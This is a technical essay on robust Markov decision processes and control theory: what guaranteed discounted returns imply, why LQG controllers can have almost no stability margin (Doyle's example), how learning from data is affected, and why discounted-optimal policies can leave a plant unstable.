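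The answer of 0 is still a valid lower bound, but a very pessimistic one. Grand-Clément proves that the Bellman equation gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular after all mixtures of its members are added. Without rectangularity, even calculating the robust value of a given policy can be NP-hard, as computing μ is. The hardness proof converts the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network once into the problem of finding the lowest possible return.

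The answer of 0 is also exactly right for a different problem, where the law may change while the system runs. The two laws can then alternate so that the system never stays in the same state. Similarly, the loop in the previous section was stable for every fixed δ but unstable when δ alternated. For a rectangular set and a policy that depends only on the current state, Grand-Clément shows that a changing law can be no worse than the worst fixed one. A robust value computed for such a set therefore also covers motors that heat up and parts that wear, as long as the law stays within the set at every step.

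A controller can also learn about a fixed plant as it runs, which the rectangular calculation may not take into account. Suppose a motor may be wired backwards, and every second step the policy must choose between two commands. The wiring determines which command earns 1 on the next step and which earns nothing. The best policy without memory tosses a coin every time and has a robust value of 24.9 with γ = 0.99. A policy with memory tosses a coin only for the first choice, sees whether that command earns the reward, and chooses correctly from then on, which gives 49.3. This set is s-rectangular but contains only two plants. If the designer adds all their mixtures, memory no longer helps, because in one of the new plants each command works at random half the time and the controller has nothing to learn.

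Some models restrict nature but can still be solved step by step. In one that Grand-Clément describes, called "lightning does not strike twice", the transition law may depart from nominal at most k times in a run. Adding the number of departures so far to the state restores a Bellman equation. This assumes that the controller can tell when a departure has happened, although in practice it usually sees only the next state.

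### Where the set comes from

A set built from data might not include the true law. If the set has a 95% chance of including it, the bound on the expected return holds with a probability of at least 95%. This probability describes how often the data collection would produce a valid bound, so it doesn't mean that 95% of runs will go well.

Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, studies systems whose disturbances have an unknown distribution. He considers all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one and proves that, for a suitable distance, the robust optimal cost is a high-probability upper bound on the policy's true expected cost. He also gives a counterexample in which optimising for the observed distribution alone produces a cost estimate that fails to be such a bound at high confidence levels, however large the sample. A policy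 optimised on one sample tends to fit chance features of that sample, so its estimated performance is often better than its true performance.

If the deployed system has a different disturbance distribution from the system that produced the data, more data only partly tightens the bound on the loss. Ramani splits this bound into a statistical part, which typically vanishes as the sample grows, and a part caused by the mismatch, which remains.

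### How much a small model error can cost

A policy's return on the wrong model can be far from its true return even if every transition probability is nearly right. To see how far, let v and v' be the expected returns of the same policy under two models, P and P'. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every state and action, the two models' next-state distributions are within ε in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

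Write Pv for the average of v over the next state under P. Each return is the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state, so subtracting one equation from the other gives

v − v' = γ·(P − P')v + γ·P'(v − v')

The first term is the cost of using the wrong law for one step. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, an L1 distance of ε means that at most ε/2 of the probability moves from some next states to others. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so this move changes the average by at most (ε/2)/(1 − γ). The second term carries forward the errors of later steps. If D is the largest difference between v and v', then

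D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and so D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a single wrong transition can eliminate all the remaining return, and the other because the model can be wrong at every step.

The true loss can be almost as large. Suppose a robot never crashes in the nominal model, where its expected return is 100, but really crashes with probability 0.005 after each step. The L1 distance between the nominal and true transition laws is 0.01, and the true expected return is 1/(1 − 0.99·0.995) = 66.9, a loss of 33.1. A more careful argument, using the fact that at least 1 − ε/2 of the probability does not move, gives the same 33.1 as the largest possible loss. The robust Bellman equation for all laws within 0.01 of the nominal one also gives a worst-case return of 66.9.

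Estimating a transition probability near one half to within 0.005, with 95% confidence, takes about 38,000 trials of the same action in the same state.

L1 distance is also a poor measure of many physical errors. For the balancing robot with coin-toss pushes, the next lean takes one of two exact values. If a is 1.201 instead of 1.2, both values shift slightly for a robot leaning by 5, so the two distributions have no outcome in common and their L1 distance is 2, the largest possible. Measures that account for how far the outcomes move, such as the Wasserstein distance, give a small value here. Ramani's results cover both kinds of measure. But the error in the next lean still grows with the current lean, so a set with the same radius at every lean may be too small when the robot leans far and needlessly large when it is nearly upright.

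### What a guaranteed return of 95 allows

Now suppose a robot earns 1 per step until it crashes and 0 afterwards, with γ = 0.99. The best possible return is 100, and the designer has proved that the robust value is at least 95. If the crash comes after T steps, the return is

1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(T−1) = 100·(1 − 0.99^T)

For T = 300, the return is 95.1. The rewards after step 300 are worth only 4.9 points, so losing all of them leaves the return above 95. A policy that crashes after exactly 300 steps on every run, under every model in the set, therefore satisfies the bound. At 50 steps per second, it crashes after six seconds. The proof is correct, and the bound holds for every run as well as for the average.

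The same guarantee limits early crashes much more tightly. If the robot crashes before earning anything on a fraction p of runs, its expected return is at most 100·(1 − p), so p cannot exceed 5%. More generally, a crash within the first T steps reduces a run's return by at least 100·0.99^T from the maximum of 100. Since the expected return is at least 95, the average reduction is at most 5, and the probability of such a crash is at most 0.05/0.99^T.

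| Crash within the first | Largest probability that a guaranteed return of 95 allows |
|---|---|
| 0 steps (immediate) | 5% |
| 50 steps | 8.3% |
| 100 steps | 13.7% |
| 200 steps | 37.3% |
| 299 steps or more | 100% |

These limits are exact: for each row, some policy reaches the stated probability and still has an expected return of 95.

The number is easier to interpret if the discount is treated as a 1% chance that the run ends at each step. The chance that a run is still going after T steps is then 0.99^T, and the expected return is 100 times the probability that the run ends without a crash. A guaranteed return of 95 therefore means a crash probability of at most 5% over a mission of random length, averaging 100 steps. That may be a sensible requirement for a short task, but it guarantees almost nothing about a robot that has to work all day.

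A designer can try to cover later crashes by requiring a higher guaranteed return. With γ = 0.99, limiting the probability of a crash within 1,000 steps to 1% requires a guarantee of 99.99996 out of 100, and no realistic estimate of a return is that precise. Raising γ to 0.9999 gives late crashes more weight, so the requirement becomes 9,910 out of 10,000, but it also makes the model-mismatch bound much worse. As a share of the largest possible return, that bound is γε/(2(1 − γ)), so keeping it at 49.5% requires a model about 100 times more accurate, with ε about 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

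### Average reward

The long-run average reward per step has no discount. A run averages 1 if it never crashes and 0 if it ever does, however late, so the policy that crashes after 300 steps scores 0 and fails. A guaranteed average of 0.95 means that at most 5% of runs ever crash, which is far stronger than the discounted guarantee.

The long-run average is also far more sensitive to the model. If the uncertainty set allows any crash probability above zero at every step, even one in a billion, then in the worst case the robot eventually crashes with probability 1 and its robust average is 0. The average is 0 whether the robot lasts a minute or a century, so it cannot be used to tell the two apart.

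Without a discount factor, the contraction argument also disappears. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, study the equation that takes its place. For a set that allows nature to choose separately at each state, it reads

u(s) = max over policies at s of min over laws at s of E[ r − α + u(s') ]

where α is the long-run average and u(s) measures the advantage of starting in state s. When the equation has a solution, α is the best average the policy can guarantee against a law that may change with the history, and a policy without memory achieves it. Against a law that nature must fix in advance, the best guaranteed average can be different.

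The equation may have no solution. In the crash example, it requires α = 0 at the crashed state but α = 1 at a steady state that the robot never has to leave. Wang and Si prove that a solution exists if, in every model in the set, some policy can lead from any state to any other, apart from states that every run eventually leaves for good. They also require the sets of laws and randomised actions to be closed and to include all mixtures of their members. They cite earlier work in which no policy was optimal for the average reward, or the optimal policy needed the whole history to choose its actions.

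A robot that can get up again may satisfy this condition, but its average reward is then the fraction of steps it spends upright. If it stays upright for 300 steps between falls and takes 10 steps to get up, its average is 300/310, or about 0.97, which passes a threshold of 0.95 even though the robot keeps falling.

### Tail risk, quantiles and target returns

Other criteria keep the discount but use a measure other than the mean return. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages the return over only the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. If that average must be at least 95, immediate crashes can occur on at most 0.5% of all runs instead of 5%. But discounting still gives late events little weight, so the policy that crashes after 300 steps passes. All its runs return 95.1, so its worst tenth also averages 95.1.

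When crashes happen at random, the worst runs can have returns far below the mean. Suppose the robot has a 0.05% chance of crashing after each step. Its expected return is 95.3, which meets the original requirement, but the worst tenth of its runs average only 57.9.

CVaR is itself the lowest expected return over a set of models, but that set isn't rectangular. Nature may make any run up to ten times as likely, and this limit applies to the product of all the changes along the run, so what nature may do at one step depends on what it did before. Grand-Clément describes a common alternative, which applies CVaR afresh at every step. Nature may then multiply each transition probability by up to ten, which gives an sa-rectangular set and an ordinary robust Bellman equation. In the example, the crash probability rises to 0.5% per step and the value is 66.9.

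That number is easier to calculate but harder to interpret, because it is no longer the average over any stated fraction of runs and can depend on when the rewards arrive as well as on how the total return is distributed. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, only the entropic risk measure avoids this dependence on timing. That measure averages an exponential of the return and is closely related to exponential-cost control.

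A quantile criterion instead sets a return that a given share of runs must reach. In the crash example, a run returns at least 95 exactly when the robot lasts 299 steps or more. Requiring this return on 95% of runs therefore limits earlier crashes to 5% of runs. The bound on the expected return limited these earlier crashes only loosely, and it allowed every run to crash after step 298. The quantile criterion does not limit how bad the remaining 5% of runs are, so the robot may crash immediately on all of them.

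The robust version of this criterion is a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target return that holds for every model in the set. One approach includes the reward earned so far in the state and uses a new reward, given only at the end of a fixed-length run, which is 1 if the total has reached the target and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this new reward is the probability of success, so solving the robust Bellman equation backwards from the last step gives the bound. The larger state space requires more computation. It also allows the worst-case transition probabilities to differ for each running total, which can make the bound pessimistic if the real plant is fixed.

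For the robot with a 0.05% chance of crashing after each step, the probability of a return of at least 95 is 86%. If the uncertainty set allows crash probabilities up to 0.5%, the guaranteed probability is 22%. These probabilities are more informative than an expected return, but they still depend on the designer's choice of target. The policy that always crashes after 300 steps is certain to reach 95 but would never reach 99.9, because that requires the robot to last 688 steps.

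## Why can the lowest expected cost leave almost no stability margin?

A robust value requires an uncertainty set, but many designers don't use one. They minimise the expected cost on the nominal model and hope that the resulting controller will also tolerate a slightly different plant. Theory supports this hope for one classic problem, in which sensors measure the whole state. If the sensors measure only part of the state, the controller with the lowest expected cost can go unstable when the motor is 0.1% stronger than in the model.

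### What LQR gives for free

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a sum of squared states and squared control inputs for a linear plant with a fully measured state. Take a robot in continuous time whose lean x changes at the rate x + u, and let the cost per second be q·x² + u², where q sets how much a lean matters compared with motor effort. With u = −k·x and an initial lean of 1, the total cost is

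(q + k²) / (2(k − 1))

for k above 1, and infinite otherwise. The best gain is k = 1 + √(1 + q), which is never below 2. If the motor delivers m times the commanded force, the lean changes at the rate (1 − mk)·x and shrinks as long as m is above 1/k. So the motor may lose half its strength or gain any amount.

The same robot shows where the phase margin comes from. An oscillation at frequency ω that goes once around the loop comes back multiplied by −L, where L = k/(jω − 1), and the loop is on the verge of instability when L = −1. With the best k,

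|1 + L|² = (ω² + 1 + q) / (ω² + 1)

which is at least 1, so L always stays at least 1 away from −1. A phase lag rotates L around zero and can bring it to −1 only where |L| = 1. Any such point is at least 60 degrees from −1.

MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) state that any LQR controller tolerates every relative error at the plant's input whose real part is at least −0.5, provided that the cost puts positive weight on every state and input and contains no products of states and inputs. But a large phase margin doesn't imply a large delay margin. With q near 0, the robot has a phase margin of 60 degrees and tolerates a delay of 0.60 seconds. With q = 1000, the phase margin is 88 degrees, but the loop reacts so fast that a delay of 0.047 seconds uses up the whole margin.

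LQR controllers that run in steps have smaller guaranteed stability margins than continuous ones. The robot with a = 2 and k = 1.5, whose margins were 0.667 to 2 in gain and 29 degrees in phase, is an LQR design, because this k stabilises it with the least motor effort. For a robot whose lean grows by a factor a per step, the least-effort design tolerates gains from a/(a + 1) to a/(a − 1) and a phase lag φ with cos φ = 1 − 1/(2a²). At a = 10, it tolerates a motor only 11% too strong. Sampling the a = 2 robot about seven times as often reduces a to 1.1 and widens the margins to 0.52 to 11 in gain and 54 degrees in phase. Postlethwaite (2000), in *Re: question about robustness of LQR controllers*, an emailed reply to an engineer, states the general rule that sampled margins approach the continuous ones as the sampling rate rises.

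*Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) also notes that the guarantees are generally weaker in discrete time. With two states they can vanish altogether, as Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, show with this plant:

x₁(t+1) = 2x₁(t) + x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + u(t)

The cost per step is (x₁ + x₂)² + σu². If σ is small, control adds little to the cost, and the best controller holds x₁ + x₂ close to zero. But when x₂ = −x₁, the first equation becomes x₁(t+1) = x₁(t), so the state stays where it is and adds almost nothing to the cost. The controller leaves a pole just inside the stability boundary, and raising the gain by a fraction 2√σ, or 2% when σ = 0.0001, is enough to push it outside.

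### Doyle's example

When the sensors measure only part of the state, the controller has to estimate the rest. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem is to find the controller with the lowest expected cost when the disturbances and sensor noise are random with known Gaussian statistics. The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the model and corrects it with each measurement, and the LQR gain then acts on the filter's estimate as if it were the true state. The designer can work out the two parts separately, which is called the separation principle.

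It would be natural to expect the LQR margins to survive in some reduced form. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, settled the matter with a counterexample, and the paper's entire abstract reads "There are none." His plant, with a prime marking a rate of change, is

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + n

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, which hits both states equally, and n is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of q·(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Writing x̂₁ and x̂₂ for the estimates, the optimal controller is

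u = −f·(x̂₁ + x̂₂)
x̂₁′ = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d·(y − x̂₁)
x̂₂′ = x̂₂ + u + d·(y − x̂₁)

with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now let the motor deliver m times the commanded force, while the filter still assumes m = 1. If the controller could measure both states, the closed-loop poles would be the roots of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the loop would be stable for every m above 2/f. With the filter there are four poles, and the last two coefficients of their polynomial are

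d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df and 1 + (1 − m)df

Both must be positive for stability. The second is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df).

| q and σ | df | Stable gains with the filter | Stable gains with both states measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 16 | 0.92 to 1.063 | above 0.50 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 0.92 to 1.056 | above 0.47 |
| 100 | 149 | 0.94 to 1.007 | above 0.16 |
| 1000 | 1135 | 0.97 to 1.0009 | above 0.06 |

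For any choice of q and σ, the system becomes unstable if the motor is more than 6.25% too strong. Raising q makes the controller push the state toward zero more strongly, and raising σ makes the filter give more weight to its measurements. Doyle remarks that control engineers had often used these two adjustments to make their designs less sensitive to error. Here both make the design more sensitive, although a higher q widens the margin when the full state is measured.

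### Why the estimator loses the margin

A steady extra force v on the motor, which the filter knows nothing about, shows what goes wrong. Ignore the noise and wait until nothing changes. Let e₁ and e₂ be the estimation errors, true value minus estimate. Subtracting the filter's equations from the plant's gives

0 = e₁ + e₂ − d·e₁
0 = e₂ + v − d·e₁

so e₁ = v and e₂ = (d − 1)·v, and the estimate of x₁ + x₂ is wrong by d·v. The first plant equation requires the true x₁ + x₂ to be zero at rest. A controller that measured both states would therefore command no force at all. The LQG controller acts on an estimate of −d·v and commands a force of df·v, in the same direction as the disturbance. With q = σ = 1000, an unexpected force of 1 produces a command of 1,135.

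The small-gain theorem uses this gain. The command has the same sign as the force, so a motor that is too strong by a fraction 1/(df) is enough to make the signal sustain itself. This gives the upper limit in the table.

The separation principle gives no protection because it depends on an exact model. When m = 1, the command cancels out of the error equations, and the estimation errors die away whatever the controller does. When m differs from 1, the term (m − 1)·u remains, so the command disturbs the estimate while the estimate drives the command, creating a feedback loop that was absent from the design. The filter is also badly suited to a motor error, which pushes only x₂. It corrects both estimates by the same amount because it was designed as if all unexplained motion came from w, which pushes both states equally.

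A controller can be optimal and still have almost no stability margin. An unstable loop has an infinite average cost, so the controller with the lowest cost must stabilise the nominal plant. But that cost is calculated only for the nominal plant, so it doesn't indicate whether the controller would also stabilise nearby plants.

### The same result by policy search

Doyle's controller comes from solving equations with a known model. Venkataraman and Seiler asked whether reinforcement learning would find the same controller. They converted Doyle's example to time steps of 0.1 seconds and set both the state weight and the disturbance variance to 1000. The policy had four adjustable parameters and received only the measurement. They took 100 gradient steps from each of 30,000 random starting points.

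| | Average cost | Stable gains | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG controller | 1.373 × 10⁵ | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best policy found by search | 1.488 × 10⁵ | 0.9633 to 1.0109 | 0.33° |

The search came within 8.3% of the optimal cost and found a policy that becomes unstable if the motor is 1.1% too strong. Venkataraman and Seiler computed the costs and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs, so sampling error can't explain the fragility. A poor optimiser can't explain it either, because better optimisation would have made the margin smaller. The cause is the objective itself, which favours fragile policies. The experiment doesn't show how an ordinary learning algorithm would perform with limited data.

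In their second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, policies with similar costs had very different margins. Across 25 searches, the cost stayed between 0.0075 and 0.0085, close to the optimum of 0.0072, while the balanced disk margin ranged from a factor of 1.013 to a factor of 1.31. Comparing returns would therefore hardly distinguish a policy that tolerates a 1% error from one that tolerates a 31% error.

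A natural remedy is to train with stronger random disturbances. On Doyle's example this makes the margins worse, as the formula for d predicts, because a larger σ means a larger df. Venkataraman and Seiler attribute this to the difference between a disturbance and a model error. (Adversarial training, in which a second program picks the disturbances, has to respect the same distinction.)

They therefore varied the motor itself by multiplying its command on each training run by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b. They tried values of b from 0.1 to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin increased in both examples. The nominal cost also increased, so b controls the tradeoff between performance and robustness.

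This works for an average cost over unlimited time because an unstable loop has infinite cost, so instability over any range of δ that training can draw makes the average infinite too. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) builds this into the problem by minimising the average cost only over controllers that stabilise every plant in the distribution, and it assumes that at least one such controller exists. With b = 0.1, an exact minimiser must therefore keep the loop stable for all gains between 0.9 and 1.1. The argument doesn't hold for training runs of finite length, because even an unstable loop has finite cost over a finite run. It also covers only the errors that the designer randomised.

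### How fragility raises the price of learning

A designer might reply that a narrow margin is harmless if data can pin down the plant accurately enough. Lee and colleagues calculate how much data that takes. A learner receives N recorded runs of a plant with an unknown parameter θ and must return a controller. The excess cost is the amount by which this controller's cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true θ. They prove that, for the least favourable plant in a small neighbourhood, the expected excess cost of any algorithm is at least

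H / (4·N·I)

I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one run reveals about θ. H is the sensitivity, the second derivative of the cost with respect to the designer's value of θ, evaluated at the true value.

With N runs, a good estimate of θ has a squared error of about 1/(N·I). Designing for a slightly wrong θ raises the expected cost by about H/2 times that squared error, which gives the formula H/(2·N·I). Lee and colleagues show that the plain approach, which fits the model and then designs the LQG controller as if the fit were exact, attains this value as N grows. No other method can improve on it by more than a factor of two.

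Their main example resembles Doyle's. It is the two-state plant above with only x₁ measured, an unknown motor strength θ, and random disturbances that hit both states equally. In this example σ is both the sensor noise variance and the weight on control effort, so a small σ corresponds to the large q and σ in Doyle's. As σ shrinks, the optimal cost and the information per run both approach constants, while

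H ≈ 2048·σ^(−3/2)

Making σ 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the required number of runs by 1,000. When the controller measures both states, H grows only as σ^(−1/2), so the same change multiplies the sensitivity by 10. A better sensor makes learning harder because it permits a more aggressive controller, which depends more heavily on the model. A stable variant of the plant has the same exponent, so the effect doesn't require an unstable plant.

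In another example, the sensor reads x₁ + s·x₂. As s grows, the optimal cost approaches a constant, but the sensitivity grows in proportion to s and the information falls as 1/s², so the bound on excess cost grows as s³. Exciting the plant more strongly during data collection reduces the bound by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

The theorem covers only algorithms that return a fixed linear controller, not one that keeps adapting, and it applies only once N is large enough. With less data, a fixed robust controller that ignores the data may do better. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, reach a compatible conclusion for fully measured plants. Robust control performs better when data are scarce, because it can stabilise a plant from a coarse estimate, but training on randomised models reaches the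 best possible rate as data accumulate.

The theorem also assumes that some value of θ describes the plant exactly. If the designer has fixed another coefficient of the model at a value wrong by ε, Lee and colleagues find an excess cost that scales as ε²·H, and no amount of data removes it. Models of real plants always have such errors. I think this is a more serious obstacle to replacing a stability margin with more data than the sample count is, because H can be arbitrarily large, depending on σ.

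### Getting the margin back

Doyle suggested reducing the fragility in his example by designing the filter for noise that isn't really there, and he and Gunter Stein developed the idea into a method called loop transfer recovery. The designer assumes fictitious noise at the motor, so the filter attributes unexplained motion to unexpected forces, which a motor of the wrong strength also produces. As the assumed noise grows, the loop approaches the one with full measurement.

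For Doyle's plant with q = σ = 1, we can replace the true disturbance in the filter's design with noise that enters only at the motor, and then calculate the cost under the true noise:

| Noise assumed in the filter's design | Stable gains | Cost relative to optimum |
|---|---|---|
| True disturbance, on both states | 0.92 to 1.06 | 1 |
| At the motor, intensity 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 1.02 |
| At the motor, intensity 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 2.5 |
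| At the motor, intensity 10,000 | 0.60 to 2.5 | 27 |
| At the motor, intensity 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.0 | about 600 |

So more noise can help or hurt, depending on where it enters. A filter that reacts strongly to every measurement also passes on the sensor noise, and the last column shows the resulting loss of performance. With a quiet sensor, the loss is much smaller.

The method has limits. *Closed-Loop Control of a Piezo-Fluidic Amplifier* (2020) notes that a controller that runs in discrete time steps may not recover the full LQR margins. *Nonlinear Feedback Linearization and LQG/LTR Control* (2025), which applies the method to a power generator, states that the plant must have no zeros in the right half-plane. Such a zero means that some growing input produces no output, and it also affects the margins of controllers designed by other methods.

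Another remedy is to require the margin directly. H-infinity design minimises or limits the loop's largest gain, and a designer can also add such a limit to the LQG problem. MacMillan and McCuller (2026), in *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, needed such a limit for a control loop that keeps the mirrors of the LIGO observatory aligned. They computed LQG controllers for a range of trade-offs between mirror motion and lost detection range, and every one had a phase margin below 10 degrees. The usual minimum is 30. Limiting the peak of the closed-loop gain gave them controllers with acceptable, adjustable margins.

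The LIGO case matters because the small examples are easy to dismiss. Lee and colleagues call their own example contrived, and a designer who sets a sensible penalty on control effort may never meet the problem. At LIGO, the right penalty was not obvious. MacMillan and McCuller point out that interferometers rarely have a natural penalty for using the actuators, and that optimal designs for them tend to be close to instability. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design, which still seems right and is easy whenever a model exists.

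### Plants that are fragile under every controller

No remedy works if the plant makes a good margin impossible. Let T be the negative of the closed loop's response from an extra force at the motor to the command, and let ‖T‖ be its largest gain. By the small-gain limit, at least one motor error of relative size 1/‖T‖ makes the loop lose stability.

Two facts about T hold for every linear controller that stabilises the plant. If the plant has an unstable pole at p, then T(p) = 1. If it has an unstable zero at z₀, then T(z₀) = 0. When p and z₀ are close together, T has to change from 1 to 0 over a short distance, and a stable transfer function can do that only if it has a high peak somewhere. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, give the resulting bound for one such pair:

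‖T‖ ≥ |p·z₀ − 1| / |p − z₀|

Even the robot with a = 2 has a limit of this kind. Its one-step delay acts as a zero at infinity, and the bound becomes ‖T‖ ≥ 2, so no controller can guarantee stability against all motor errors of 50%. Choosing k = 2 attains the bound.

The effect is easy to feel when balancing a stick, which is manageable while looking at the top and very hard while looking near the hand. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains that the height of the point one looks at sets the plant's zero, and that the resulting limit on robustness doesn't depend on the controller. Xu and colleagues simulated a one-metre pole on a cart and hid part of the pole from the camera. For their parameters, ‖T‖ must be at least 2.1 when the highest visible point is at 0.9 metres, 3.9 at 0.7 metres and 7.0 at 0.5 metres. In the last case, whichever linear controller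 is used, some motor error of at most 14% destabilises the loop.

They then trained controllers on this task by reinforcement learning and, separately, by fitting a model to data and applying H-infinity design. Hiding more of the pole made both kinds need more data and perform worse, and sensor noise did more damage when more of the pole was hidden. The bound is for linear controllers, though Xu and colleagues cite similar ones for nonlinear and time-varying controllers. (If the error is known to be a constant change in gain, a controller that varies periodically can sometimes tolerate more than any fixed one.)

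Lee and colleagues obtain a corresponding result for controllers learned from data. In their example, the system has an unstable zero at a distance ξ from its poles, and the bound on excess cost grows as ξ^(−4) as ξ shrinks. The optimal cost grows more slowly, so the excess cost from learning eventually exceeds it.

For such plants, the useful change is to the hardware. Raising the camera's view from 0.5 to 0.9 metres lowers the bound on ‖T‖ from 7.0 to 2.1 without changing the controller. Lee and colleagues also treat the sensor as part of the design, choosing its setting to minimise the sum of the control cost and the expected cost of learning. In their example, the best setting depends on how much data the learner will have.

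## Can a policy with the best discounted return be unstable?

Doyle's LQG controllers were fragile, but each one stabilised its nominal plant, because an unstable loop has an infinite average cost. Discounting removes this guarantee. If the weights γ^t shrink faster than the costs grow, a diverging state has a finite discounted cost, and the policy with the best return can be one that lets the state diverge, even with an exact model, no noise and a perfect optimiser.

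### When stabilising costs more than it saves

Take the plant x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) with a above 1, and let each step cost x² + r·u², so that r is the price of control. The lowest discounted cost from a state x is p·x² for some number p, and the Bellman equation reads

p·x² = min over u of { x² + r·u² + γ·p·(a·x + u)² }

The best command is u = −γap/(r + γp)·x. With this command, each step multiplies the state by

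c = a·r/(r + γp)

and the Bellman equation becomes p = 1 + γ·a·c·p.

The state diverges when c is above 1. At the boundary, c = 1, the formula for c gives p = (a − 1)r/γ and the Bellman equation gives p = 1/(1 − γa). The two agree when r = γ/((a − 1)(1 − γa)), and a higher price of control makes c larger. The optimal policy therefore lets the state diverge exactly when

γa < 1 and r > γ/((a − 1)(1 − γa))

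If γa is 1 or more, no positive p satisfies the Bellman equation at c = 1, so the policy stabilises the plant whatever the weight on control effort.

With a = 2, r = 10 and γ = 0.3, the stability boundary is at r = 0.75, far below 10. The equations give p = 10.8 and c = 1.51. From x(0) = 1, the state grows to 1.51, 2.29 and 3.46, while the first four discounted costs are 3.38, 2.32, 1.59 and 1.09. The discounted costs fall by 31% per step, and their sum over all steps is 10.8.

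| Discount factor γ | Factor per step under the optimal policy | Optimal cost from x(0) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 10.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.18 | 17.4 |
| 10/21 (about 0.476) | 1 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 21.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 30.3 |

The policy stabilises the system once γ exceeds 10/21. With r = 1 the threshold is 1/3, which matches the example that the online notes *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) take from *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017).

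At γ = 0.3, any fixed gain that stabilises the plant has a cost of at least 15.7, which is 46% above the optimum. A policy that changes over time can do much better. Suppose it follows the optimal policy for 20 steps and then switches to u = −1.5x, which halves the state at every step. The policy's cost is within 0.1% of the optimum, although the state reaches about 3,900 times its initial value before the switch. The return is therefore almost the same whether or not the policy eventually brings the state back towards zero.

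### The same effect at γ = 0.99

The condition γa < 1 also matters at discount factors more typical for robots than γ = 0.3. With γ = 0.99, it holds for any a below 1.0101. If the penalty on control is large enough, the best policy may therefore leave uncorrected an instability that grows by up to 1% per step, or 2.7-fold per second at 100 steps per second.

For a = 1.005, the state doubles every 1.4 seconds without control, and the optimal policy fails to stabilise it when r exceeds about 39,000. This threshold is large only because u is the change the controller makes in a hundredth of a second. If we measure control as a change per second, the same weight is about 3.9, which is an ordinary choice when the state has a weight of 1.

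Whether this policy is a mistake depends on why the designer chose γ. If every step has a 1% chance of ending the task, the policy should put little effort into a distant future that will probably not happen. But designers often choose γ for convenience. *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues, 2022) points out that learning with a smaller discount factor needs less data, while the usual robot cost functions need a large one to produce a stable loop.

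### The loop that the value function certifies

A change of variables shows where the guarantee goes wrong. Define a scaled state x̂(t) = γ^(t/2)·x(t) and a scaled command û(t) = γ^(t/2)·u(t). Then γ^t·(x² + r·u²) = x̂² + r·û², so the discount disappears from the cost and reappears in the plant:

x̂(t+1) = √γ·(a·x̂(t) + û(t))

The discounted problem is thus an undiscounted one for a tamer plant. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, write this out for any linear plant with quadratic cost, and remark that the fact seemed to be known but that they could not find a reference. In continuous time, a discount of e^(−t/τ) has the effect of subtracting 1/(2τ) from the plant's growth rates, as You, Molu and Abraham (2025) show in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*

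Undiscounted LQR stabilises the plant it is given, which here is the scaled plant, so √γ·c is below 1. The real state may still grow at each step by any factor below 1/√γ, which is 1.83 for γ = 0.3 and 1.005 for γ = 0.99. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a linear policy's discounted cost is finite exactly when the scaled loop is stable.

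The scaling also explains the condition γa < 1. For the balancing robot, the controller with the least motor effort changed the growth factor from a to 1/a. When √γ·a is above 1, the same rule changes the scaled plant's growth factor from √γ·a to 1/(√γ·a). In the original units, the new factor is 1/(γa), which is above 1 exactly when γa is below 1. In the example, this factor is 1.67, and c approaches it as the penalty on control effort increases.

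The optimal cost V(x), called the value function, is a Lyapunov function for the scaled loop, where it falls at every step by the cost of that step. For the real loop, with x⁺ as the next state, the Bellman equation gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)·V(x) − cost now]/γ

The term (1 − γ)·V(x) is a weighted average of the present cost and all later costs, with weights (1 − γ)·γ^t. So V falls only if the present cost is above this average. In the example with γ = 0.3, the present cost is 3.38 and the average is 7.53, so V rises.

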